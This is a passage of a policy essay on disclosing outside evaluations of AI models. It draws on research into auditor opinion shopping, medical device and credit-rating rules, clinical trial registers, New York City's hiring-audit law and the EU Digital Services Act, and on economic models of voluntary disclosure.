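Early evidence suggested that switching auditors didn't help companies get a better opinion. Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that American companies were more likely to change auditors after receiving a qualified opinion, in which the auditor objects to part of the accounts. But those that switched were no more likely to get a clean opinion the next year than those that stayed.

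Comparing companies that switch auditors with those that don't can miss successful opinion shopping, because companies that switch are often in worse shape. Suppose 100 troubled companies each have a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion from their old auditor and a 50% chance from a new one. If they all switch, about 50 get an unfavourable opinion instead of about 60. But if only 5% of the sound companies that kept their auditors get one, the comparison makes switching look useless or even harmful.

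Clive Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, used data on listed British companies to test whether they obtained better audit opinions through their decisions to keep or change auditors. He modelled how a company's finances, its previous opinion and a change of auditor affected the opinion it received. He then used the model to predict the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision. The model predicted that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often, and Lennox concluded that they did shop for opinions successfully.

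By this measure, a company can also shop for a better opinion by keeping its present auditor, if that auditor is more lenient than the likely replacement. Nobody has to disclose anything, because the company hasn't changed auditors. An AI developer could do the same by hiring the same lenient evaluator for every model.

Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) later applied Lennox's approach to auditors' opinions on internal controls in the United States, in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*. They found evidence that companies shopped for clean opinions, especially where audit firms competed harder for clients. Among companies that dismissed their auditors, shopping was more likely when the dismissal came late in the reporting period, when the company presumably had a better idea of what the auditor would conclude. The finding on competition fits Skreta and Veldkamp's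 model of credit ratings.

A company may not need to change audit firms to get a better opinion. Individual partners sign audit reports in China, and *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) used those signatures to study changes of partner. It found evidence that companies there obtained better opinions by changing partners within the same firm. A change of partner would not trigger Item 4.01 in the United States. Similarly, a rule about replacing AI evaluators would miss a developer that persuaded an evaluator to assign a different team.

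None of the studies that use Lennox's method could observe the opinion that the other auditor would have given on the same accounts, so their estimates of the effect depend on how well the model predicts that opinion. The results also can't show that the more favourable opinion was wrong, because some companies may have left auditors that were too strict. The evidence supports the claim that companies' choices of auditor tilt opinions in their favour, but it does not provide a reliable count of bad accounts that passed as a result.

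The British and American studies show that disclosure did not eliminate shopping in either country. The American companies were already subject to the Form 8-K rules, and British law required some explanation from departing auditors when the companies Lennox studied made their choices. Disclosure may still have reduced shopping, but these studies did not compare companies with and without the rules, so they can't show by how much.

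### How far the analogy with AI holds

The disclosure rules work partly because a listed company must have its accounts audited every year. If it dismisses one auditor, it has to find another, and investors will notice if the audited accounts don't arrive. An AI developer that drops an outside evaluator can usually release the model without hiring another, and Illinois's annual compliance audits won't change that.

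A company also has one principal auditor at a time, so everyone knows when the auditor changes. AI developers often use several evaluators for different risks. OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5. If it named eight for a later model, the missing tester might have objected to something, been too busy, or had nothing relevant to test. A rule that applied only when a developer replaced a single evaluator would apply to few of these cases, and evaluators would not know which of the others to contact.

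Common standards make it possible to tell when two reviewers disagree. Firms A and C answered the same question about the same contract under the same accounting rules, but AISI and Apollo had no such shared basis when they tested Claude Opus 4.6. Without an agreed question, a developer could truthfully deny that two evaluators had disagreed, even if their findings were very different.

Auditors also issue a few standard types of opinion, so Item 304 can set a clear threshold based on whether the auditor would have mentioned the matter in its report. Apollo's statement on Opus 4.6 resembles a disclaimer of opinion. If a company's auditor had issued one in the past two years, the company would have to disclose it when the auditor left. AI evaluators have no standard types of opinion, so one might call a finding "concerning" while another calls the same finding a routine limitation.

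A second accountant normally reads the same contract as the first, but an AI developer may have changed its model before a second evaluator tests it. The second evaluator would need to ask what the first one found and what the developer had changed since.

The duties between accountants depend most on a regulator to enforce them. An audit firm that accepts a client without contacting the previous auditor can be fined or lose its registration. AI evaluators face no such penalty, although California will be able to remove auditors from its planned registry.

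Other parts of the accounting rules depend less on licences and common standards. Even without these, an evaluator can ask a developer which evaluators tested the model before and request permission to speak to them. A developer can publish a former evaluator's letter beside its own account of why the work ended, much as Anthropic printed Apollo's statement. Both steps require contracts that let the earlier evaluator talk.

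An audit firm can turn down a company that won't let it speak to the previous auditor and look for work among thousands of others. An AI evaluator would find it harder to turn down a developer that refused a similar request, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

AI evaluators also lack a reliable route to a developer's directors. An auditor has an audit committee to receive its objections, and AS 1301 requires the auditor to deliver them before issuing its report. The White House accord includes a board committee, and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter requests direct access to the board, but neither measure has the force of AS 1301.

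## How do other fields handle refused or unpublished assessments?

In the invented accounting case, Firm B's opinion stayed hidden because the company consulted B but never hired it. Rules in several other fields cover at least some assessments of that kind. Medical device makers in the EU must tell a certifier about earlier attempts to get certified elsewhere, and European rating agencies must list the issuers they have assessed provisionally. Drug companies must register most trials before they know the results. Employers in New York City and the largest online platforms in the EU must publish outside audits. We have good evidence on how such rules work mainly for clinical trials and the New York law, and compliance has not been strong in either case.

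### Medical devices

A manufacturer that wants to sell a heart valve in the EU needs a certificate from a notified body, the type of private certifier that the AI Act uses for a few biometric systems. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. In 2012, reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on a recalled one and found a certifier in the Czech Republic willing to approve it.

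The EU has since replaced its device rules. Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, bars a manufacturer from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. If a manufacturer withdraws its application before a decision, perhaps because it expects a refusal, the notified body must tell all the others through a shared electronic system. When the manufacturer applies to another body, it must declare any earlier withdrawal and provide information about any earlier refusal.

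The rule on withdrawals closes a gap that the AI Act may leave open. Both the manufacturer and the first body report a withdrawal, so the second body can catch a false declaration by the manufacturer.

The public learns less about failed applications than notified bodies do. The Regulation requires notified bodies to enter refused certificates in a public database, but under Article 53 only other notified bodies are told when a manufacturer withdraws an application. A manufacturer can therefore keep a failed attempt out of public view by withdrawing before the certificate is refused. It can also sound out several bodies before applying to any of them, because the disclosure duties begin with a formal application.

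Each EU country sets its own penalties for breaches. There are no known published figures on how many manufacturers have declared a withdrawal or refusal, or have hidden one. Any such figures would be hard to interpret because certifiers, known as notified bodies, have been scarce, and a manufacturer that struggles to find one has little chance to shop among several. In a 2025 paper, the Council of the European Union put the number of notified bodies under the Regulation at 51 and described bottlenecks caused by the very low number when the rules took effect in 2021.

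### Credit ratings in Europe

A company that plans to issue a bond can ask several rating agencies for a provisional view and then hire the one that offers the highest rating. EU law requires each agency to disclose the issuers and bonds it has reviewed, whether or not the issuer buys a final rating. The duty falls on the agency, so it applies even if the issuer would prefer to keep the review private.

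The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises credit rating agencies, covers this duty in its *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2022). An agency must disclose a provisional view if it concerns an existing or proposed issuer or bond, uses the agency's normal rating symbols, and indicates the rating the agency would publish if the issuer hired it. An analyst who says in conversation that a bond looks weak, without giving a grade, has probably not triggered the duty.

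The agency must publish an updated list on a public web page on the first Wednesday of each month and keep each entry there for five years. An entry gives the issuer or bond, its identification code if it has one, the type of asset and the date of the review, but not the grade. Some respondents to ESMA's consultation wanted the list to include the grade, but ESMA left it out of the standard template.

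The grade may matter less than it seems, because in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model issuers publish every rating that investors know exists. Investors can learn from the list that a rating exists, but sometimes only after a delay. For confidentiality, an agency may delay an entry until 30 days after the end of the month in which another agency publishes a rating. In ESMA's example, an agency reviews a bond on 15 March and a competitor publishes a rating on 25 May. The first agency then has until 30 June to add the bond to its list, which it publishes in July. Investors who bought the bond in May would not have known about the earlier review.

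A confidential review might never be disclosed, because disclosure is delayed until another agency rates the bond, which might not happen. One respondent argued that a review with no published rating is informative because it suggests that the issuer and the agency disagreed. ESMA thought readers could misinterpret an entry for such a review. The situation the respondent described resembles one in which an AI developer drops its only outside evaluator and releases the model anyway, which is when readers would most want to know about the evaluation.

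ESMA can fine agencies that break the underlying law, though agencies need only "make every effort" to follow the guidelines. ESMA wrote the guidelines because agencies had applied the requirement inconsistently before 2022. Agencies now publish such lists, for example Capital Intelligence Ratings' *Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2026), but no known study has examined whether they have reduced ratings shopping. Respondents complained that monitoring competitors' ratings is expensive relative to the expected benefit, and that investors must check every agency's list to follow one bond. ESMA said it would look into automating publication through its own reporting system.

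### The American proposal on preliminary ratings

The SEC's *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009) would have required a company that used a credit rating to sell securities to disclose any final ratings it had obtained but not used, and any preliminary ratings from agencies other than the one that gave the final rating. The SEC said this would tell investors when a company might have shopped for its rating. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Amends Rules Related to Credit Rating Agencies* (2009), companies would have had four business days to report later changes to the disclosed ratings, on the form they use to report a change of auditor.

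Under the draft, an agency's view of a general structure counted as a preliminary rating, even if nobody had yet chosen the loans that would go into it. Issuers also had to disclose an unfavourable view if they had altered the security since receiving it. An AI developer that has retrained its model since a failed evaluation could cite that change as a reason not to disclose the result, sometimes with good reason.

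The SEC appears never to have adopted the proposal. An SEC list of proposals from that period links another entry to its final rule but shows none for this one, though this isn't proof. A change in the law may explain why. The SEC's *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* (2009), issued the same day as the proposal, raised the idea of ending an exemption that protected rating agencies from liability for ratings quoted in offering documents. Congress ended the exemption in 2010, and the large agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. The proposed disclosures would then have appeared in far fewer documents.

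American rules still mention preliminary ratings, but more narrowly. The text on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, counts the publication of a preliminary rating as a "rating action", so one that a rating agency gives the issuer privately falls outside the definition.

### Clinical trials

In medicine, researchers must disclose a trial before anyone knows its result. Under a 2007 American law, the organisation responsible for a trial must register it on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Since 2005, many leading medical journals have asked for registration by the time the first patient enrols and have refused to publish trials that lack it. The entry states what the researchers will measure, how many patients they plan to recruit and when they expect to finish.

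If the researchers stop early, they must update the entry within 30 days and give a reason. They generally have to report the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, though they can get more time if the drug isn't yet approved. The website keeps old versions of each entry, so readers can see whether the researchers changed their main outcome measure during the trial. The law exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest drug trials, so a company can drop a drug at that stage without publishing the results.

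Trial registration seems to have changed what gets reported. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published from 2000 onwards, when registration had become normal, two did. Other things changed over those years, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat, so registration may account for only part of the fall.

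A register lets others catch researchers who change what they measure, though it doesn't prevent the change. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had said in advance they would measure, and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter.

Many clinical trial results never reach the register. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials that were due to report under the American law. About 41% reported on time and 64% reported at all. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, but the government had imposed none by the time of the study. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron,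 more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

Organisations can leave results unpublished without meaning to hide a failure. In a 2018 study of the EU's clinical trial register, Goldacre and colleagues found that 68% of trials with commercial sponsors had reported their results, compared with 11% of the others, most of them run by universities and hospitals. Universities usually have less money at stake in a drug than its maker does, so neglect probably explains much of their failure to report. When many honest organisations fail to report, a missing result is only weak evidence that the result was bad.

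Even when trial results are not reported, the register lets outsiders count how many are missing. DeVito and colleagues could calculate that 36% of results were missing because they knew which trials were due to report. Turner and colleagues similarly used the FDA's files to find unpublished antidepressant trials.

### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to have their hiring software audited each year and to post a summary of the audit on their websites. An independent auditor must compare how candidates of different sexes and races fare. The law applies to software that scores or sorts candidates if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement.

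The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. If 200 men and 200 women apply and the software advances 60 men and 42 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.7 (21 divided by 30). American federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a low ratio can keep using the software as long as it publishes the audit.

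Employers post audits directly on their own websites, and the city keeps no public collection of them. An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement depends on complaints.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer's website and its pages on job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software, and 11 had posted both. The researchers then wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

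The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and others may use it but have decided that a human makes the real choice, a judgment the law largely leaves to them. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. An employer might also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which they can count only the employers that comply.

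In interviews for a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. This is more direct evidence of unpublished audits than anything known about commercial AI evaluators, although the auditors did not name the clients and nobody has counted them. Separately, one employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may simply have stopped using the software in the city.

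An employer could have a rational motive for hiding an audit, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a federal case could cost far more. The employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to risk the fine. A law that makes companies publish evidence against themselves needs a penalty that outweighs the cost of publishing, or some legal protection for those that publish.

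The published ratios are weaker evidence that employers were hiding bad audits than they first seemed. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, even though auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many products on the market, perhaps most, fell below it. (Wright and colleagues also report that 96% were above 0.8, which would leave about 15 below it.) But in a later and larger collection, described in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

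The two figures are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over a large share of audits. But if about half of all published audits include a low ratio, many employers were evidently willing to publish one. The auditors' accounts of clients who kept their audits private are still good evidence that this happens, but the pattern in the published ratios is no longer strong evidence of how often.

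The law requires a new audit every year but does not stop employers from replacing the old one. Gerchick and colleagues often found that a new audit had overwritten its predecessor at the same web address. They had 25 reports from 2023 but could find only 13 successors from 2024. They had to drop another report because it was removed from the web before they could check it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) counted 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which later removed them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public page.

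Readers can also learn very little from a posted audit. Gerchick and colleagues found some in which the auditor had tested the software on invented applicants with randomly generated scores. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and including the missing data could have pushed many acceptable ratios below 0.8. One auditor stated whether each product had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a product. That may reflect good products, lenient standards or clients who kept their failures private.

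**Enforcement.** The city had received no complaints by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them cannot complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, which misdirected 75% of them. They also reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked, and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance where the city had found one.

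The law has still had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York City but kept using it elsewhere. This avoids the audit, but it also protects the city's applicants if the software was biased. Whether they are better off depends on how biased the human recruiters are, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

### Large online platforms

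*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out that laws requiring audits of algorithms don't always require anyone to publish the reports. But the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the report. The audit checks whether they meet their duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks their services create for society.

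The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive one with comments, or a negative one. The platform must send the report to the European Commission and its national regulator, and publish it within three months of receiving it, whatever the opinion. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say what it will do about the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't follow them, and it must publish that response too. Readers of a rejected AI evaluation would need much the same information.

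The Act also requires an auditor that could not examine something or reach an opinion to explain why in the report. Apollo's short statement on Claude Opus 4.6 served the same purpose, but Anthropic and Apollo published it by choice.

Platforms may redact confidential information from the public version, along with anything that would endanger security or harm users. Regulators still get the full text and the reasons for each redaction. A platform therefore can't use redactions to hide a finding from everyone, as a developer can when its contract with an evaluator lets it decide what is disclosed.

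The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. Most of the first audits appeared in late 2024, and several platforms published audits that gave them negative opinions, as the rule requires. The quality of the audits is harder to judge because platforms choose their own auditors. The Act bars fees that depend on the result and limits other business between platforms and their auditors, but it doesn't require a platform to list the audit firms it approached before choosing one. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading design and poor access to data, so it gives little indication of how the Commission would treat a withheld audit.

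### What each model prevents

These fields use four basic models, and some combine two of them.

| Model | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by the applicant (medical devices) | Presenting a second attempt as the first | False declarations, unless someone else also reports the attempt |
| Record kept by the assessor (European credit ratings, withdrawn device applications) | Hiding that an assessment took place | What the assessor found, and informal advice |
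| Registration in advance (clinical trials) | Dropping a study without trace, or changing its question unnoticed | Late or missing results, and studies exempt from registration |
| Publication of every report (New York City, large platforms) | Withholding a completed report because it is unfavourable | Work that never became a report, and weak methods |

In the earlier case, two evaluators found that a model gave dangerous help with pathogens, a third found nothing, and the developer mentioned only the third. With no disclosure rule, the reader put the probability of a hazard at 16%.

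If the developer had to declare earlier evaluations to each new evaluator, the third evaluator would know about the first two and could ask what they had found. It might then write a more careful report, but the reader would still see one clean report and could still arrive at an estimate of 16%.

If the evaluators kept a record, the reader would know that two other evaluations took place, and could infer that both were unfavourable and arrive at 87%. But a developer that had withheld a favourable report for security reasons would have no way to show that it was favourable, because the record doesn't include results.

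Registration would also show what each evaluator planned to test and when its results were due. The reader could then rule out that the other two were testing for something irrelevant, such as cyberattacks. If one of them stopped early, the entry would record that and the reason. A duty to publish reports would reveal less about an abandoned evaluation, since there may be no report.

If companies had to publish everything, the reader would have all three reports and would not have to guess. This is the strongest of the four models when companies obey it, but it fails easily when nobody can tell which reports should exist, as in New York, where each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The EU avoids that problem with online platforms because the Commission decides which ones the Act covers and publishes their names, so everybody can see when one of them posts no audit.

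Publication also works less well where a full report could help an attacker or a competitor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain and the possible harm to outsiders was severe. The paper did not measure which regimes worked best. Tests of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons meet all three conditions, so a regulator might receive the full results while the public learns only that a test took place and what the outcome was.

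## Should disclosure be compulsory, and how could the rule be written?

Economists showed in 1981 that a company may reveal bad news about its product even if no law requires it, because customers will assume the worst if it stays silent. This reasoning fails when customers don't know whether the company has tested the product, which is usually the case with outside evaluations of AI models. A law could make developers disclose those evaluations or their results. But a developer can avoid such a duty by testing less, so the law's effect depends partly on whether testing is also compulsory.

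### Why silence should reveal bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a seller of boxed apples. The box holds up to 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted them, and the seller may stay silent but can't lie. A seller with three apples would get a better price by promising "at least three" than by saying nothing, so buyers can infer a silent seller's box is empty. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have promised seven. Every seller therefore does best by giving the true number. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year, and economists call the process "unravelling".

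If everyone knew which outside evaluations of an AI model had taken place, a duty to publish would add little to a ban on false statements like the one in California's SB 53. Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of credit ratings relies on the same reasoning.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers often withhold such information. In its model, managers receive private information only some of the time, so investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

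The same uncertainty protects an AI developer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models, each from a different developer, are hazardous. Half of the developers in each group commission an outside test that is always right, and they publish only good results. Customers then see 350 clean reports and 650 silent developers. Of the silent developers, 150 are hiding a bad result and 500 never tested, including 150 whose models are hazardous. A silent developer's model therefore has a 46% chance of being hazardous (300 out of 650). That figure is far too low for the models that failed, all of which are hazardous, and too high for the untested models, of which 30% are hazardous.

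In general, if a model is safe with probability q, and customers think there is a chance x that the developer has a conclusive result, silence should lower their estimate that the model is safe to:

q(1 − x) / (1 − xq)

The estimate falls to zero if x is 1, as in Grossman's example, and silence provides no information if x is 0. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) uses the same formula for drug trials that may be inconclusive.

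People may draw weaker conclusions from silence than the formula implies. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. Some players had private information. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and the players who heard nothing tended to be too optimistic.

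Leaks are not a reliable substitute for a rule either. Schaefer (2022) found that a greater chance of a leak makes bad news harder to hide, but it also makes investors think better of a company that stays silent when nothing leaks. A manager with bad news then has more to gain from silence.

### How a duty to disclose could reduce testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that sellers will choose not to test their products only if the law makes them disclose what they learn, a result they called paradoxical. Without such a law, customers have no reason to believe a seller that claims not to have tested, because it could be hiding a bad result. A disclosure law lets customers take silence as a sign that the seller doesn't know, so the seller can safely remain ignorant.

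In a hypothetical market, customers will pay a developer a total of $100 million for a model they know is safe, and $1 million less for each percentage point of probability that it is unsafe. They initially put that probability at 30%, so an untested model earns $70 million. An outside test is always right and costs $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for an audit at the second of their four assurance levels.

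| Rule | Expected income if the developer tests | Income if it does not test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, and customers assume that developers test | $69 million | Nothing | Test |
| No duty, and customers assume that developers don't test | $90 million | $70 million | Test |
| Duty to publish any result | $69 million | $70 million | Don't test |
| Testing and publication both compulsory | $69 million | Not allowed | Test |

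Without a duty to disclose, testing pays whatever customers assume about silent developers. A developer that tests has a 70% chance of a clean result, which it can publish to earn $100 million. If the result is bad, it stays silent. It then earns nothing if customers assume that every developer tests, but still earns $70 million if they assume that developers don't test.

If developers must publish their test results, customers know that a developer with no published result has not tested, so they pay $70 million for its model. Testing gives the developer a 70% chance of $100 million and a 30% chance of nothing. That is also worth $70 million on average, but the developer has to pay for the test. If 1,000 developers skip the test for this reason, customers buy 300 hazardous models, and nobody, including the developers, knows which ones they are.

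If the law requires testing as well as disclosure, developers no longer have this choice. Each pays $1 million, and customers learn which models are safe. Grossman's reasoning then applies too, because everyone knows that a test took place. In theory, customers would infer from a developer's silence that its model had failed, even without a duty to publish, but the experiments suggest that many real customers would not.

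Compulsory testing solves the problem only for the tests the law requires. If the law requires one outside evaluation, a second is still voluntary, and having to publish the result discourages the developer from commissioning it. The developer may also choose an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to settle on simple pass/fail ones, and that a higher certification standard could give buyers better information. The law would therefore need to specify which risks the evaluator must cover and how much time and access the evaluator must have.

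A very demanding test could also reveal little overall if few developers took it. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-maximising certifier ensures that only some sellers learn their quality, which leaves buyers unsure about the rest. A regulator that wanted transparency would prefer a less precise test that more sellers took. For AI, this might mean a basic outside test for every major model and a deeper one where the basic test raised concerns.

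The deterrent also depends on how customers value certainty. In the example, each percentage point of doubt costs the developer the same amount. Dahm and colleagues show that a firm that must register its trials publicly will run them only if each further improvement in a drug's reputation is worth more than the last. They think this is realistic for drugs, because in one study the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the value of all new drugs. Suppose many hospitals refuse to buy an unproven AI model, so an untested one earns only $50 million. A developer with a duty to publish would then prefer to run the test, which is still worth $69 million.

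Repairs change the calculation more. Suppose a developer can fix a hazard for $10 million and confirm the fix with a $1 million test. Testing is then worth about $96 million, even if the developer has to publish the first result. The objection is therefore strongest for hazards that are hard to fix and for outside tests that mainly help to sell the model, because a developer that tests to find faults has a reason to keep testing.

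No known study has measured how AI developers would respond to such a duty. Dahm and colleagues wrote mainly about trials that companies run after a drug is on sale, many of which are voluntary. Outside evaluation is also voluntary under SB 53, but signatories of the EU's Code of Practice usually have to commission it. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. There is no sign that it declined for fear of disclosure, but a duty to publish the result would have given it another reason to decline.

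### Other objections

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that describing particular safeguards, or how a developer tests them, could reveal weaknesses to attackers. It adds that developers may be reluctant to disclose results that make their safeguards look inadequate. An outsider can't tell which of these reasons explains a missing result, so the developer should not be the only one to decide what is too dangerous to publish.

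A disclosure rule could give different readers different amounts of detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants supported sharing general insights widely while reserving details for trusted technical bodies. Even a test's outcome alone might encourage attackers while a weakness in the safeguards is unfixed. The rule could delay publication until the developer fixes the weakness or a final deadline passes.

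**Trade secrets.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of facts too commercially sensitive to publish. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) offers a theory of why managers disclose selectively when some of their information could affect the company's future earnings. If customers know that a company has real secrets, they have another innocent explanation for its silence, and unravelling becomes less likely.

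A bare list of evaluations would reveal few secrets. It might reveal an unannounced model, but the list could omit that model's entry until release. Full findings are harder to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers, who said information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

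Technology can protect some of these secrets. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface reveals its questions to the developer, and developers almost never share their models' weights. AVERI's test of a Google model protected both. According to MINT, the parties used an approved list of redactions to the code and checks built into the hardware, but outsiders still had to trust Google for part of the process. Such a system can produce a score without revealing the questions or the weights, but it can't help when the evidence itself is secret, as in METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. No publication rule fully answers that objection, though a regulator could still receive the evidence.

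If a test is unreliable, a false alarm could cost a developer sales and damage its reputation. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies be able to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions at set points, with their objections included in the final record where appropriate. An arbitrator could settle remaining disputes. They also suggest that evaluators record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see the results, which would make it harder for either side to redefine the test afterwards. A register could let a developer dispute a finding, but label the test invalid only if the evaluator or an arbitrator agreed.

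An unfavourable finding can become obsolete when the developer fixes the fault. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to no longer be treated as valid when those conditions change. The original finding should remain visible but be marked as outdated, because otherwise a developer could clear its record with a trivial update. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the developer publish which of the evaluator's recommendations it intends to adopt, and then report on its progress. Readers could then see both the original fault and the evidence that the developer had fixed it.

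**Candid early advice.** Developers may ask experts fewer questions if every conversation creates a public record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that developers may be more willing to host a review that is kept entirely secret. It also notes that courts may be able to demand internal documents once a company has shared them with an evaluator.

A disclosure rule could exclude conversations in which the expert doesn't see an unreleased model or confidential test results, and could keep draft reports private. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks. If this protection covered the act of reporting but not harm from the fault itself, a developer could not escape responsibility for the harm by disclosing the fault. Any disclosure rule would still discourage some candour, because the work it is supposed to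 reveal includes testing early models and giving honest private advice.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that AI developers have targeted researchers over their work and instructed some to redact their findings. To guard against retaliation, a contract can include the developer's promise not to sue an evaluator for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Requiring evaluators to make a statement might also protect them, because the developer couldn't accuse them of choosing to speak.

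A developer can still punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, without having to explain why. A public list might show a pattern of critical evaluators being dropped, but the developer would still decide whom to invite. Only a rule that let someone else choose the evaluators, as under the proposal for a common fund, would remove that power.

### What the law could make public

The least public option is to notify a regulator, which would receive the name of every evaluator and the full findings. Customers wouldn't see the results, so the developer wouldn't lose sales over a bad one unless the regulator acted on it. In the invented market, this preserves most of the incentive to test. However, the public would have to rely on the regulator, and governments also withhold information. Semafor reported that organisations from both the left and the right had asked the Trump administration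 to release an AI security framework it had declined to publish. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing how many evaluations each developer began, completed and abandoned every year, which would supply the missing total without revealing any findings.

A second option is a public list of engagements without their findings. In theory, this has almost the same effect as compulsory publication, because customers should read silence about a listed test as bad news. Dahm and colleagues found that a compulsory register, combined with a database in which companies may post their results, can therefore bring all the results into the open. A list also discourages testing for the same reason that compulsory publication does. In practice, it is milder than publication only if readers don't infer bad results from silence.

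The list would have to be compulsory, because in the same model voluntary registers have no effect. A company that registers a trial and then publishes nothing looks as if it is hiding a failure. Companies therefore don't register, since without registration they look as if they ran no trial.

Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to a compulsory register of trials. If doctors could predict exactly when companies run trials, a voluntary results database alone would reveal everything and encourage more trials. Otherwise, society has to choose between more trials and better information about each one. Most people who rely on an AI model probably know even less than doctors about which tests to expect, and this strengthens the case for a register.

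Publishing findings gives readers the most information, including readers who would otherwise misread a gap in a list. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. It favors continuous assessment over occasional reviews partly because developers may be more willing to commission a review when they expect a good result. A fixed schedule prevents developers from deciding on that basis.

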